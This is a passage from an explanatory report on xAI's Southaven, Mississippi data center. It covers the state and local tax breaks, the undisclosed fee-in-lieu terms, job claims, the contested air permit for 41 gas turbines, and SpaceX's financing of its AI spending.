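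| AVAIO Digital, Brandon | $6 billion | At least 60 | Up to $100 million |
| xAI, Southaven | More than $20 billion | "Hundreds" | Roughly $20 million to $100 million |

The battery plant would create at least twice as many permanent jobs as xAI's project for less than a tenth of the money. AI data centers normally create few jobs relative to their cost, because much of the money goes to chips that are made elsewhere and need only a small staff to look after them. The size of the investment is therefore a poor guide to the project's effect on local employment. It matters more for tax revenue, although the exemptions and reduced property taxes weaken that link too.

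### Whether xAI has to spend $20 billion

The press release doesn't require xAI to spend $20 billion, and no other document that xAI or the state has made public appears to either.

The Mississippi Development Authority, the state's economic development agency, approved two state agreements with MZX Tech on the morning of December 30, the day of Musk's post, according to its *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The minutes have a January date at the top, but the agency's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) confirms that the meeting was on December 30. One is a "Data Center Enterprise Performance Agreement" between the agency and MZX Tech. The other is a fee-in-lieu agreement, under which MZX Tech pays DeSoto County and Southaven a negotiated fee instead of normal property tax.

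For both agreements, the minutes list only the title, the parties and the relevant law. They give no investment figure or number of jobs, so they don't show what xAI agreed to do. At the same meeting, the agency capped a film company's rebate at $113,497. A dollar figure is more to be expected for a rebate, which the state pays out, than for an exemption, which is tax the state doesn't collect.

The full agreements could set a minimum investment, since a "performance agreement" presumably requires something from the company in return for its tax exemptions. That minimum need not be $20 billion, because a state can set the requirement for a tax break far below what a company says it plans to spend.

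Two later agenda items also leave the question open. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026) for February 24 lists a fee-in-lieu agreement with MZX Tech, the county and the city for final approval, again without an amount. Another of the authority's agendas lists up to $600 million in industrial revenue bonds for MZX Tech to build and equip a power plant in DeSoto County. xAI apparently planned to buy the bonds itself, so the money would come from the company, not the public. The full $600 million would be 3 percent of $20 billion.

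For Amazon's project, Reeves had signed legislation that provided $44 million for infrastructure and a $215.1 million loan to Madison County, according to SuperTalk's *Gov. Reeves signs legislation bringing $10B investment from Amazon Web Services*. xAI's project required less from the state, which used incentives that were already law. Bill Cork, head of the Mississippi Development Authority, said xAI hadn't asked for special tax treatment and was using "the same incentives" as other data centers, according to *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center* (Corder and Tyson, 2026).

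This meant legislators had no occasion to negotiate a spending commitment with xAI specifically. It also limits what the state loses if xAI spends less than it announced. A sales tax exemption on equipment costs the state nothing until the company buys equipment, so a smaller project gets a smaller tax break. The lack of a binding total is therefore a bigger problem for anyone relying on forecasts of jobs and local revenue than for the state's sales tax revenue.

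### First reactions

Reeves thanked Musk, who praised the "insane execution speed by xAI and the state of Mississippi". Musselwhite said that any city in the world would love to have the project. At a meeting of Southaven's aldermen two days before the announcement, he had forecast that xAI would bring DeSoto County $60 million a year by 2028, including $20 million for the city's general fund, according to DeSoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*. The governor's press release was less specific about local revenue. At the same meeting, the aldermen approved $3.46 million in improvements to State Line Road, funded by xAI's subsidiary.

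Many residents came to the meeting to complain. The Safe and Sound Coalition, a local group opposed to xAI's developments, demanded an immediate halt to operations at the Southaven power plant, according to The Daily Memphian's *Packed room challenges Southaven board over xAI*. Its founder, Shannon Samsa, who works in health care, presented a petition with more than 700 signatures and told the aldermen that "not all money is good money". The petition had more than 900 signatures by the afternoon of the announcement.

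Residents complained mainly about the turbines, and DeSoto County News reported that they accepted that the new data center would bring jobs. But the data center and the power plant are hard to separate. Armstrong described Southaven as part of the world's largest supercomputer and "also home of the power" behind it, and a third building full of chips would need a lot more electricity. The governor's press release mentions the power plant only as a nearby xAI property and doesn't discuss its turbines or their emissions.

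AVAIO's data center also faced opposition. In Brandon, more than 1,000 people had signed a petition asking for guarantees that it wouldn't affect their utility bills or air quality. But AVAIO was due to get its power from the utility Entergy, while xAI was already running its own turbines near homes.

The announcement also brought the NAACP's and the SELC's concerns about air pollution back into the news. xAI didn't immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about them, and the state development agency didn't immediately answer the AP's questions about how much tax revenue Mississippi would give up. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue*, which the NAACP later sent before suing over the Southaven turbines, lists Reeves among its recipients.

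## The tax breaks and local agreements behind the deal

xAI pays less tax in Southaven than an ordinary business would, mainly because of two programs that were already in Mississippi law. The state waives most of its own taxes under its Data Center Incentive, and the city and county accept a reduced fee in place of property tax. A bond issue for the power plant probably saves xAI some sales tax as well. The laws are public and xAI's contracts aren't, so outsiders can work out the largest discount the city and county could legally have given, but not the one they gave.

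### The Data Center Incentive

To qualify for the tax breaks, a company must invest at least $20 million in a Mississippi data center and create at least 20 full-time jobs that pay at least 125 percent of the average state wage. Lin (2026) puts that average wage at about $49,700 in *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?*, so the jobs must average about $62,100. The definition of a data center in FindLaw's *Mississippi Code Title 57. Planning, Research and Development § 57-113-21* covers companies that use technology or workers "to store, manage or manipulate digital data", so almost any computing business could meet it.

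A company that qualifies is exempt from these state taxes:

- sales and use tax on materials and equipment for building or expanding the data center
- sales and use tax on replacement hardware, software and other technology needed to run it
- income tax on the company's earnings
- franchise tax, a tax on the capital a company uses in the state

Mississippi charges use tax in place of sales tax on goods that a company buys elsewhere and brings into the state, which is how most AI chips would arrive. The exemption for replacements is especially valuable to an AI company because it has to buy new chips every few years. The income tax exemption saves a company money only in years when it makes a profit.

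The length of the exemptions is less clear. Lin gives ten years for the sales and use tax exemption. The Mississippi Governor's Office gives ten years for the income and franchise tax exemptions in its summary of the same incentive for Compass Datacenters. The section of the law that lists the taxes sets no time limit. All the exemptions probably last ten years, but xAI's contract would give the actual term.

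The governor's press release about xAI mentions only the sales and use tax exemption. The Associated Press reported that the state would also waive income and franchise taxes, which is consistent with the law. But it dated the incentives to 2024, apparently confusing them with a separate package that legislators passed that year for Amazon's data centers. That package permanently exempts equipment from sales tax for companies that invest at least $10 billion and create 1,000 jobs.

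xAI uses the older, general program, and its requirements used to be stricter. Until 2019 a company had to invest $50 million and create 50 jobs that paid 150 percent of the average wage. Legislators said at the time that the state needed lower thresholds to attract data centers, and that the Mississippi Development Authority had asked for them. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that studies subsidies to business, told Lin that the program was "created for an industry that doesn't exist anymore". xAI's announced investment is a thousand times the minimum.

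The Mississippi Development Authority decides which companies qualify and signs a contract with each one. The contract must let the state recover money from a company that breaks its terms, and the agency reviews every company once a year. Lin points out that some other states have no such protections. But the agency can only enforce what a contract requires. If xAI's contract requires only the legal minimum, the company could keep its exemptions by creating 20 jobs and spending 0.1 percent of the investment it announced.

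### How a fee-in-lieu agreement works

A data center owner in Mississippi normally owes property tax each year on the land, the building and the computers inside. This tax supplies about 75 percent of a typical county's revenue. A fee-in-lieu agreement lets a large investor pay less. The legislature created these agreements in 1989 for projects of more than $100 million, according to *Law Elevated*, an article on Mississippi's tax incentives. A 2018 bill lowered the minimum to $60 million (LegiScan, *MS SB2479*).

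The county and city negotiate the fee with the company, within limits set out in the statute, which FindLaw also publishes:

1. The fee must be at least one-third of the property tax that the company would otherwise owe, including school taxes. A fixed dollar fee has to meet the same minimum every year.
2. Schools must receive at least their usual share of the money.
3. The agreement can last up to 30 years, but no single piece of property can have the reduced rate for more than ten.
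4. The agreement binds future county boards and city governments.

The ten-year limit matters much more for a building than for chips. The owner has to pay full tax on a building after ten years, but a server from 2026 will probably be gone by 2036, and its replacement can start a new ten-year period. So xAI may never pay full property tax on its chips while the agreement lasts. The reduced fee can also cover equipment that the company leases.

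The Mississippi Development Authority has to approve each agreement, but the county judges whether it got a good price. The Mississippi Attorney General's Office (2022) wrote that the agency may approve an agreement only "to the extent that it complies with the statute".

### What Southaven and DeSoto County agreed

The county's tax assessor and tax collector are also parties to the fee-in-lieu agreement that the Mississippi Development Authority approved for MZX Tech in December 2025. The minutes don't include its percentage or length. The agreement on the agency's February 2026 agenda could be a revision of it, but the Office of Governor Tate Reeves had already referred to "agreements" for xAI's "projects", so there may be one for the data center and another for the power plant.

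The fee could be as low as one-third of the normal tax. The Associated Press called the reduction substantial. The fee seems likely to be close to that minimum, since few local governments would risk losing a $20 billion project over a higher fee.

The percentage xAI pays DeSoto County under the agreement apparently doesn't depend on how much the company spends or how many people it hires. Lin reported in July 2026 that Madison County is the only Mississippi county that ties the percentage to targets of this kind. Amazon must create 700 jobs there by 2036, keep them for five years, and invest $10 billion by 2030, or pay the county a higher fee.

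According to Strebig, the city gave MZX Tech its 51-acre police and fire training ground on Tulane Road, where xAI planned another data center, in exchange for 69 acres along Swinnea Road and $40 million for new city facilities. The cash alone is about $780,000 an acre, roughly nine times what xAI reportedly paid per acre for the power plant site across the road. The city will have to spend some of that money replacing the training ground. Still, $40 million is twice what the mayor expects xAI to bring the city's general fund in a year, and unlike the tax revenue, it doesn't depend on how an assessor values used chips.

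Alderman Charlie Hoots said xAI had "made an offer the city couldn't really refuse". But he cast the only vote against the design of the new data center, because so much was under way and "nothing is finished". Southaven's zoning rules treat data storage as a kind of warehouse, which an owner may build on industrial land. Hoots wanted an ordinance on data centers because, he said, "we don't have any control of it". The city owned the training ground, so it had more bargaining power there than over xAI's other sites.

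### Why xAI lends money to itself

On October 14, 2025, the Mississippi Development Authority approved up to $600 million in bonds for the power plant. The issuer is the Mississippi Business Finance Corporation, which issues bonds for private projects. xAI is the planned buyer, so one xAI company would borrow from another through the corporation.

The most likely reason for this arrangement is a tax saving, though the minutes don't give that as the reason. A business that finances a project through the corporation's bonds can get an exemption from sales and use tax, according to Holmes County's *Info Processing Tax Incentives*. The Data Center Incentive covers equipment for a data center but might not extend to a power plant down the road, so the bonds could provide an exemption for the plant. At Mississippi's general sales tax rate of 7 percent, the exemption could be worth up to $42 million,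 but the real saving would be smaller because some of the $600 million would pay for labor and other things without sales tax.

### An illustration: $10 billion of computing equipment

If xAI installed $10 billion of computing equipment in Southaven, half of the announced investment, the sales tax at 7 percent would be $700 million, and the state would waive all of it. This is an illustration, not an estimate of xAI's actual taxes.

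Property tax takes more steps. Mississippi taxes business property on 15 percent of its value, so $10 billion of equipment has an assessed value of $1.5 billion. The city's proposed rate for fiscal year 2026 was 40.45 mills, according to DeSoto County News' *Southaven Mayor Presents FY26 Budget Proposal*. A mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value. The full city tax in the first year would therefore be $60.7 million:

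$10 billion × 0.15 × 0.04045 = $60.7 million

At the legal minimum of one-third, xAI would pay the city $20.2 million and save $40.5 million.

The county and the schools tax the same equipment. Mayor Musselwhite forecast $60 million a year for DeSoto County, including $20 million for the city. If all of that comes from property fees and each government gets its normal share, the combined tax rate is roughly three times the city's, or about 121 mills.

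The table also assumes that the equipment is taxed on its full price in the first year and loses a fifth of that price each year afterward.

| Tax on $10 billion of equipment | Normal tax | xAI pays | xAI saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sales tax, once | $700 million | $0 | $700 million |
| City property tax, first year | $60.7 million | $20.2 million | $40.5 million |
| All local property tax, first year | $182 million | $61 million | $121 million |
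| All local property tax, five years | $546 million | $182 million | $364 million |

Over five years, xAI would pay $182 million and save almost $1.1 billion, about two-thirds of it in sales tax. If the fee were one-half of the normal property tax instead of one-third, the payments would rise to $273 million. If xAI replaced all the equipment at the same price after those five years, while its sales tax exemption was still in force, the state would waive another $700 million.

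Fortune (2026) reported a similar calculation by Sherwood News for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta plans to buy about $35 billion of GPUs for the site. At a combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56 percent, the exemption is worth about $3.3 billion.

### Would xAI have built there anyway?

These savings are a loss to the public only if xAI would have bought the equipment in Mississippi without them. The Mississippi Development Authority says it wouldn't collect this revenue if the companies went elsewhere, and calls the incentive "the entry fee for a competition that Mississippi did not design". Mississippi does face competition. Lin reports that 38 states give data centers direct tax incentives, and all 38 exempt at least some computing equipment from sales tax. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says states have long exempted manufacturers'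 equipment for the same reason, to keep companies investing in it.

Tarczynska replies that officials often subsidize projects that "would happen even without these subsidies". In Georgia, state auditors estimated in 2025 that companies would have built 70 percent of the state's data centers without the tax exemption. Georgia gave up $474.2 million through the exemption in fiscal year 2025. The auditors found that it added over $1.2 billion in value to the state's economy, but only a fraction of that comes back as tax. They also warned that repealing an incentive could make a state look hostile to business.

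xAI had stronger reasons than most to choose this spot, because it already had a data center and turbines nearby. It also bought the MACROHARDRR building a week before the state approved its tax exemptions. (This last point is weak evidence, because the incentive is close to automatic and xAI could expect to get it.)

xAI had no formal property tax break in Memphis, according to The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes*, but it still built two data centers there. It is therefore unlikely that xAI would have left the region over property tax. But it could have put the third building in Tennessee, where it later got a permit for another one. Mississippi's incentives probably mattered most in xAI's choice between the two states. That choice still matters a lot to DeSoto County, which collects nothing from a building in Tennessee.

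### The new revenue

Musselwhite calls the project a "win-win", DeSoto County News reported, and says the money will pay for police, parks and roads without federal grants. He expects $20 million a year for the city's general fund, about a quarter of the $83.3 million in the proposed 2026 budget. Police accounted for $27.2 million of that budgeted fund. Homeowners were facing a tax increase because the state had just ordered DeSoto County to raise its property assessments. Even after a cut in the city's rate, Musselwhite expected a typical homeowner to pay about $379 more a year.

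His forecast for the city is almost exactly what the illustration gives for the first year of $10 billion in equipment at the minimum fee. He hasn't published his calculation and the match may be chance, but it suggests that the forecast is achievable if xAI spends even half of what it announced. (The county total can't be checked this way, because the illustration borrows its tax rate from the same forecast.)

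Keeping the revenue at that level would be harder, because chips lose value quickly. Under the assumptions above, the city's fee would drop from $20.2 million in the first year to about $4 million in the fifth. To keep paying $20 million a year, xAI would have to buy billions of dollars of new equipment every year, which it may well do. But if the city uses the first year's money to hire police officers, it will still have to pay them in the fifth year, even if the fee has fallen.

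xAI has a longer tax record in Memphis, where it paid about $12.5 million in Shelby County property taxes for 2025. The county projected almost $28 million once the second data center was on the tax rolls, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. The City of Memphis also collects its own tax. The Daily Memphian had earlier found that xAI's expected combined bill of more than $30 million was far lower than its reported investment implied. Southaven faces the same risk, because announced investment can be a poor guide to taxable value. DeSoto County's forecast is more than twice Shelby County's projection, even though xAI pays a reduced rate in Mississippi. To meet that forecast, Southaven would need much more taxable equipment than the Memphis figures suggest, even allowing for differences between the two states' tax rules.

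Amazon's project is expected to bring much more revenue to local governments than to the state. Lin reports an estimate of over $1 billion in ten years for Madison County and its schools, city and community college. The state economist's office projected that the state would receive $41.3 million during construction and $153.7 million over the first 15 years of operation, which together are less than a third of the sales tax on $10 billion of equipment. So local officials can be right that a data center transforms their budgets, even if the state gives up more than it collects. Percy Bland, the mayor of Meridian, for example, expects the Compass campus to double his city's budget over eight to ten years.

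Diorio argues that the benefits of data centers "far surpass the cost" of the exemptions. His group commissioned a report from the accounting firm PwC, which put the direct state and local taxes from Mississippi's data centers at $141 million for 2024. That figure predates xAI's arrival in the state and does not show how much tax the state waived.

Fee payments for MACROHARDRR itself may not have started yet. According to Lin, fee-in-lieu agreements begin once a data center is operating and the company has invested at least $60 million. Strebig listed the building as under construction in September 2026.

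### "Hundreds" of jobs, or 100

The governor promised "hundreds of permanent jobs". Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, gives a figure of 100 for a development of six data centers. He links it to a Mississippi Today article from January 8, the day of the governor's announcement, so the figure probably predates the plan for six buildings. Both figures could be correct if 100 people work at the data center and the governor also counted the power plant and contractors elsewhere in the county. Neither Harress nor the press release breaks down the numbers.

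The difference matters for the cost of each job. The table uses 500 for "hundreds" and the $700 million in sales tax from the illustration:

| Permanent jobs | Where the number comes from | Investment per job, at $20 billion | Sales tax waived per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Legal minimum | $1 billion | $35 million |
| 100 | Harress | $200 million | $7 million |
| 500 | One reading of "hundreds" | $40 million | $1.4 million |

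One hundred workers earning the program's legal minimum wage would make about $6.2 million a year in total. The waived sales tax would cover their pay for more than a century. xAI's engineers and technicians may earn much more than the minimum, but even at three times that wage, the waived tax would cover more than 30 years of pay.

On jobs alone, the critics are right by any of these figures. John Mozena, president of the Center for Economic Accountability, an advocacy group, accuses Mississippi politicians of giving away a decade of tax revenue to "brag to voters" about high-tech jobs. His organization named the Compass project in Meridian the worst economic development deal of the year. Supporters have a better argument on local revenue, and that argument depends on the fee agreement.

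### The undisclosed terms

Harress reported in November 2026 that the details of data center deals in Mississippi "remain hidden from the public" and linked to a Commercial Appeal article from March about xAI's project in Southaven. He had asked xAI, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator to confirm the plans for the Spam data center but got no answers.

Madison County publishes its estimates of Amazon's yearly fees. A company may have good reason to keep such fees private, since competitors, including Amazon's, could use them to estimate how much equipment it has. Amazon will pay about $28 million in 2027 for five completed data centers. The Canton school district expects more than $7 million of that year's money, rising to $17 million in 2029, according to States Newsroom's *Canton and Madison County schools anticipate millions of dollars*.

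Parents in Canton can compare those amounts with what the schools receive. Southaven residents have only the mayor's round numbers for 2028. To check his forecast, they would need the fee percentage, the property it covers and a yearly estimate. Publishing these wouldn't require xAI to reveal what chips it uses or how it trains Grok.

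## The air permit for 41 permanent turbines, January to March 2026

Federal law requires a state to publish a draft permit and take comments before it approves a major new source of air pollution. The air permit for xAI's power plant therefore went through public review, while the terms of the company's tax agreements stayed private. According to MDEQ's *MZX Tech LLC*, an online record of the site's permits, the comment period for draft permit 0680-00119 opened on January 16, 2026. A hearing in Southaven followed on February 17, and the state's Permit Board approved the permit on March 10. xAI had been running temporary turbines on the same land since the summer of 2025.

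### The plant xAI applied to build

Desoto County News' *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant* summarizes MDEQ's public notice. The plant would have 41 gas turbines of three models:

- 17 Solar PGM-130s
- 16 Solar Titan 350s
- 8 ProEnergy 6000PEs, which are converted jet engines

The PGM-130 is probably the stationary version of the trailer-mounted SMT-130, which has a nameplate rating of about 16.5 megawatts. If the PGM-130 has the same rating, the 17 PGM-130s would supply about 280 megawatts, and the other 24 turbines would have to average about 38 megawatts each for the plant to reach 1.2 gigawatts.

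That total is three to four times what the first computer cluster at Colossus 2 needs. But it is at most half of the 2.4 to 3 gigawatts that the Memphis sites would need if xAI reached 2 gigawatts of IT power, so the finished plant wouldn't be enough for everything xAI had announced.

MDEQ estimated that the plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of pollutants such as NOx, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (carbon-based gases that also help form smog), which made it a major source. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* gives the application's totals as over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of other pollutants a year.

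The greenhouse gas figure of 6 million tons a year is consistent with running the turbines at full power all year. They would produce about 10.5 million megawatt-hours and emit about 0.57 tons per megawatt-hour, which is normal for simple-cycle turbines. At the efficiencies General Electric gives for the TM2500, a combined-cycle plant would emit about 28 percent less for the same electricity, or roughly 1.7 million tons less a year.

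NOx is probably about a third of the 1,300 tons. The permit for Colossus 1 allows 87 tons of NOx a year from 15 turbines, which have about 247 megawatts of capacity if they have the same rating as the SMT-130s in Southaven. At the same rate per megawatt, the new plant would emit about 420 tons, though the legal limit could be higher or lower.

### How regulators choose the controls

The application proposed selective catalytic reduction for NOx, oxidation catalysts for carbon monoxide and organic compounds, and low-emissions combustion. Low-emissions combustion usually means mixing the gas with extra air before it burns, which keeps the flame cooler without water. The NOx rate in the application was 2 parts per million of exhaust, compared with 25 for the temporary turbines that rely on water injection.

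A plant of this kind has to use the best available control technology, which regulators usually identify from the top down. The applicant lists every control that exists for the type of equipment, removes those that wouldn't work on it, and ranks the rest by how much pollution they prevent. It has to choose the most effective control unless it can show that the cost, energy use or side effects are unreasonable, in which case the next control on the list gets the same test. The regulator then sets an emission limit based on the chosen control.

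For NOx from a gas turbine, selective catalytic reduction combined with cleaner combustion normally ranks at or near the top of the available controls. xAI would have had difficulty arguing that this was impractical, because it had already put catalysts on 14 trailer-mounted turbines at the site. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality later described the permit's limits as "the most stringent" that apply to turbines at a major source. That is the state's assessment of its own permit, but a limit of 2 parts per million would be about as low as gas turbine permits go.

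Under this procedure, regulators generally accept the type of plant a company proposes and ask how clean it can be, so they rarely make an applicant build a combined-cycle plant instead. xAI therefore largely decides whether to emit the extra 1.7 million tons of greenhouse gases.

A permit also makes emissions easier to check. Federal turbine standards, which apply alongside the permit, require owners to show through continuous monitoring or regular tests that they meet the NOx limits. The permit sets no deadline for finishing the plant, but under federal rules a permit of this type normally lapses if construction doesn't start within 18 months, which here means by September 2027.

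### What the air modeling had to show

xAI also had to show that the plant wouldn't make the surrounding air too dirty. Its consultants would have used a computer model that combines the planned emissions with the height and temperature of the stacks and years of weather records. The model calculates how much of each pollutant would reach the ground at many points around the site.

The plant's pollution, added to what is already in the air, must stay within the national standard. A second limit, called an increment, restricts how much dirtier the air may get. Increments protect areas where the air is cleaner than the standards require, as Alabama's environmental regulator explains in a document on another power plant (ADEM, 2026). Suppose the standard for a pollutant is 9 units and the increment is 4. Where the air already has 8 units, a new plant can add only 1. Where it has 3, the plant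 can add 4, although the standard alone would allow 6.

Ozone is harder to model because it forms in sunlight from NOx and organic compounds, often many miles downwind of the turbines. Local ozone readings were already above the federal limit. A plant can still get a permit in that situation if its own contribution is too small to count as causing or worsening the violation. Much of the later dispute was about whether xAI had shown that its contribution was that small.

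### The EPA's turbine rule of January 2026

A day before MDEQ opened the comment period, new federal emission standards for gas turbines took effect. The final rule from the EPA (2026) sets minimum standards for new turbines and bases the NOx limit for one category on selective catalytic reduction. It also creates a category for stationary turbines in temporary use.

A fact sheet from the EPA (2026) sets two conditions for the temporary category:

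1. The turbine can burn fuel at a rate of up to 850 million British thermal units an hour. A simple-cycle turbine of that size produces very roughly 80 to 90 megawatts, so all of xAI's trailer-mounted turbines are well below the limit.
2. It can stay in place for up to 24 months. If it stays longer, the EPA treats it as never having been temporary, and the owner can be liable for breaking the normal standards from the start.

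Some companies had wanted the EPA to treat portable turbines as nonroad engines, the legal category for equipment such as bulldozers and portable generators. The agency controls emissions from nonroad engines through standards for manufacturers rather than permits for each site. The rule includes an exemption for such turbines, but *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*, by xAI's Southaven consultant, Trinity Consultants, says the exemption "will not be available" until the EPA adopts emission standards and certification requirements for them.

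*EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Clark Hill, is more upbeat about what the rule means for the industry, saying it significantly reduces permit obligations for certain turbines. But by its account, a turbine qualifies if it has a permit as a temporary turbine or meets a definition of "mobile source turbine" that the EPA had not yet issued in late May. xAI's temporary turbines in Southaven had no permit.

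The NAACP (2026), in its comment on the draft permit, wrote that the EPA had "recently confirmed" that temporary turbines need permits before construction. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) also described xAI as defying the EPA. But in July the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality still called the turbines mobile sources and said that MDEQ had used its "discretion" under the state's EPA-approved air plan.

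The two sides could read the rule differently because it sets emission standards, while the permit requirement comes from the Clean Air Act's permit program and the state's plan. A turbine can be temporary under the EPA's standards and still need a permit. Mississippi could therefore argue that the new rule did not change its exemption. The weak point in that argument is that the exemption depends on the turbines being "mobile", while the EPA's rule classifies temporary turbines of this kind as stationary, at least until the agency adopts nonroad standards.

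The NAACP has the better reading on that point, though its wording is a little too broad because a single small turbine might emit too little to need a major source permit. But xAI had 27. The NAACP took the question to federal court in April.

The 24-month period in the EPA's rule determines only which emission standards a turbine has to meet. It is separate from the twelve-month period in Whitlock's letter to xAI, during which Mississippi excused the turbines from permits altogether.

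### The hearing, and how MDEQ answered the objections

MDEQ first scheduled the February 17 hearing for a Southaven library, but it took place at Northwest Mississippi Community College. Floodlight reported that hundreds of people attended. About 30 spoke, according to Our Tupelo (2026), and the Mississippi Free Press described the opposition as unanimous.

Much of the anger was about noise. Devan Jenkins, whose family has lived nearby for five generations, described a "deep, constant" drone. MDEQ had already said in its notice that the board wouldn't consider noise, property values or jobs, because those were matters for local zoning authorities. That correctly describes an air permit's scope, but it left residents without a hearing on the problem many of them noticed most. It also meant that supporters couldn't base their case on the project's economic benefits.

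The NAACP objected mainly that the draft left out the 27 turbines already at the site. MDEQ hadn't included them in its emissions estimate or required the best available controls for them. The NAACP wanted the board to stop xAI from running them, withdraw the draft, and start again with every turbine included. MDEQ said these turbines didn't need a permit because they were temporary and mobile. It also said they all had pollution controls, which the NAACP (2026) disputed in a press statement on the day of the vote.

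MDEQ was right only in a loose sense. All 27 turbines were supposed to have some kind of control, but 13 used water injection, whose NOx rate was about twelve times that of the catalyst systems. In March, the Mississippi Free Press described a plan for the permanent turbines to replace the temporary ones, so leaving out the temporary ones would have mattered less. But the NAACP was right to worry about both sets running at once. Supply problems delayed some of the permanent turbines, and xAI brought in dozens more temporary ones. The state's July agreement lets some of the temporary turbines stay until July 2027.

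Critics also criticized the modeling. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) says that MDEQ relied largely on xAI's analysis, which minimized or ignored pollution from the plant and other nearby sources. The NAACP said that the draft underestimated fine particles and formaldehyde. Regulators and xAI responded that the modeling showed the plant would meet all applicable air quality standards with the required controls.

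Applicants normally do their own modeling, so that part of the criticism is weak. Leaving out nearby sources would be a real error because the standards apply to the total amount of a pollutant in the air. Underestimating formaldehyde could also matter because of the 10-ton threshold for toxic pollutants.

The last technical objection was about offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other nearby sources that make up for a new plant's emissions. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that MDEQ's rules required them because the Memphis area, including Southaven, fails the federal smog standard. MDEQ instead issued the type of permit meant for areas that officially meet the standards, and the EPA lists DeSoto County as one of those areas.

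The official listing strongly supports MDEQ's position, but it may not be decisive, because federal regulations also provide for offsets when a plant in an area listed as clean would add to a violation of the standards. This objection therefore also depends on whether xAI's modeling correctly estimated the plant's effect on ozone.

### A fast decision

Several residents thought that MDEQ was rushing, and emails from the agency support them. On December 22, 2025, Jeffrey Bland, MDEQ's air permit manager, sent the EPA a first draft of the department's findings. He wrote that "upper management" wanted the findings out for public comment by January 15, according to Our Tupelo (2026). He asked for any comments by January 6, which gave the EPA 15 days over the holidays. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that MDEQ officials later admitted basing the timeline on xAI's schedule.

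The comment period lasted about a month, and the board refused requests to extend it. MDEQ emailed notice on Thursday, March 5, that the board would vote the following Tuesday, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). MDEQ issued its responses to public comments that Saturday, the Memphis Flyer reported. Board members received a 1,600-page document of public opposition only days before they voted. The meeting was in Jackson, nearly three hours' drive from Southaven, on the day of the state's primary elections. The NAACP asked for a one-week delay but didn't get one.

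The process took about seven months from the application. The Clean Air Act gives a state up to a year after an application is complete, so MDEQ could have granted the extra week, and probably several months, without missing the deadline. A quick decision isn't necessarily a bad one, but the main objections were about what the modeling had left out, and a board with a few days to read 1,600 pages was unlikely to find such a gap by itself.

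xAI had also made the plant part of a promise to the White House. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reported that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, met President Trump a week before the vote, at an event where technology companies committed to paying for their data centers' electricity. She said that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts as its supercomputer's "primary source" of power, the same capacity as in the permit application. That would have made a refusal awkward, though there is no direct evidence that it influenced the board.

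At the meeting, Brent Mayo of xAI told the board that the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law". Jason Haley, who lives in the neighborhood next to the turbines, said residents could reach the company only through the mayor. Nobody from the community spoke in favor, according to Floodlight. The board approved the permit unanimously and issued it the next day.

### The appeal

On April 9, 2026, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition. The appeal concerned only the permit for the permanent plant and relied mainly on the arguments about modeling and offsets.

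In Mississippi, the first step in such an appeal is a formal evidentiary hearing before the same Permit Board that issued the permit. The hearing was held on November 9 and 10, seven months after the appeal. *Air permit being discussed for Mississippi SpaceXAI* (Yepez, 2026) described it as a fact-finding mission. The board upheld the permit, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

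The board was reviewing its own decision, and its unanimous vote in March made a reversal in November unlikely. Still, The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* was slightly unfair to the board in saying that MDEQ had "ruled in favor of itself". By law, MDEQ officials hold only two of the board's seven seats, according to MDEQ's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). The heads of state offices for health, wildlife, oil and gas, marine resources, and agriculture, or their appointees, hold the others.

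The appeal apparently didn't delay construction, since the state's July agreement attributes the delays to suppliers. The permit was still in force in early December 2026. The groups can next appeal the board's decision to chancery court, a state court. It normally decides such cases on the evidence the board has already heard, so the two days of testimony in November could matter more there than they did to the board.

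## SpaceX, outside customers and who pays for the computing, February to November 2026

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026, less than four weeks after the announcement in Southaven and before the Permit Board approved the power plant. Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion. Musk controlled both companies, so he remained in charge of the data centers. xAI was losing billions of dollars a year, but its new owner had a profitable business in the satellite internet service Starlink.

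In June, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. It offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX expected to keep $74.4 billion of that after costs, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk would hold about 82 percent of the votes, so the new shareholders help pay for data centers like MACROHARDRR but can't overrule him on how many to build. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported that the shares were trading below $135 by early August.

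### What SpaceX spends on AI

The share sale made xAI's finances public in much more detail. SpaceX reports them in its AI segment, which also includes the social network X. The figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from the prospectus, and those for the second quarter from ICT Business.

| Period | AI revenue | AI operating loss | AI capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
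| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |

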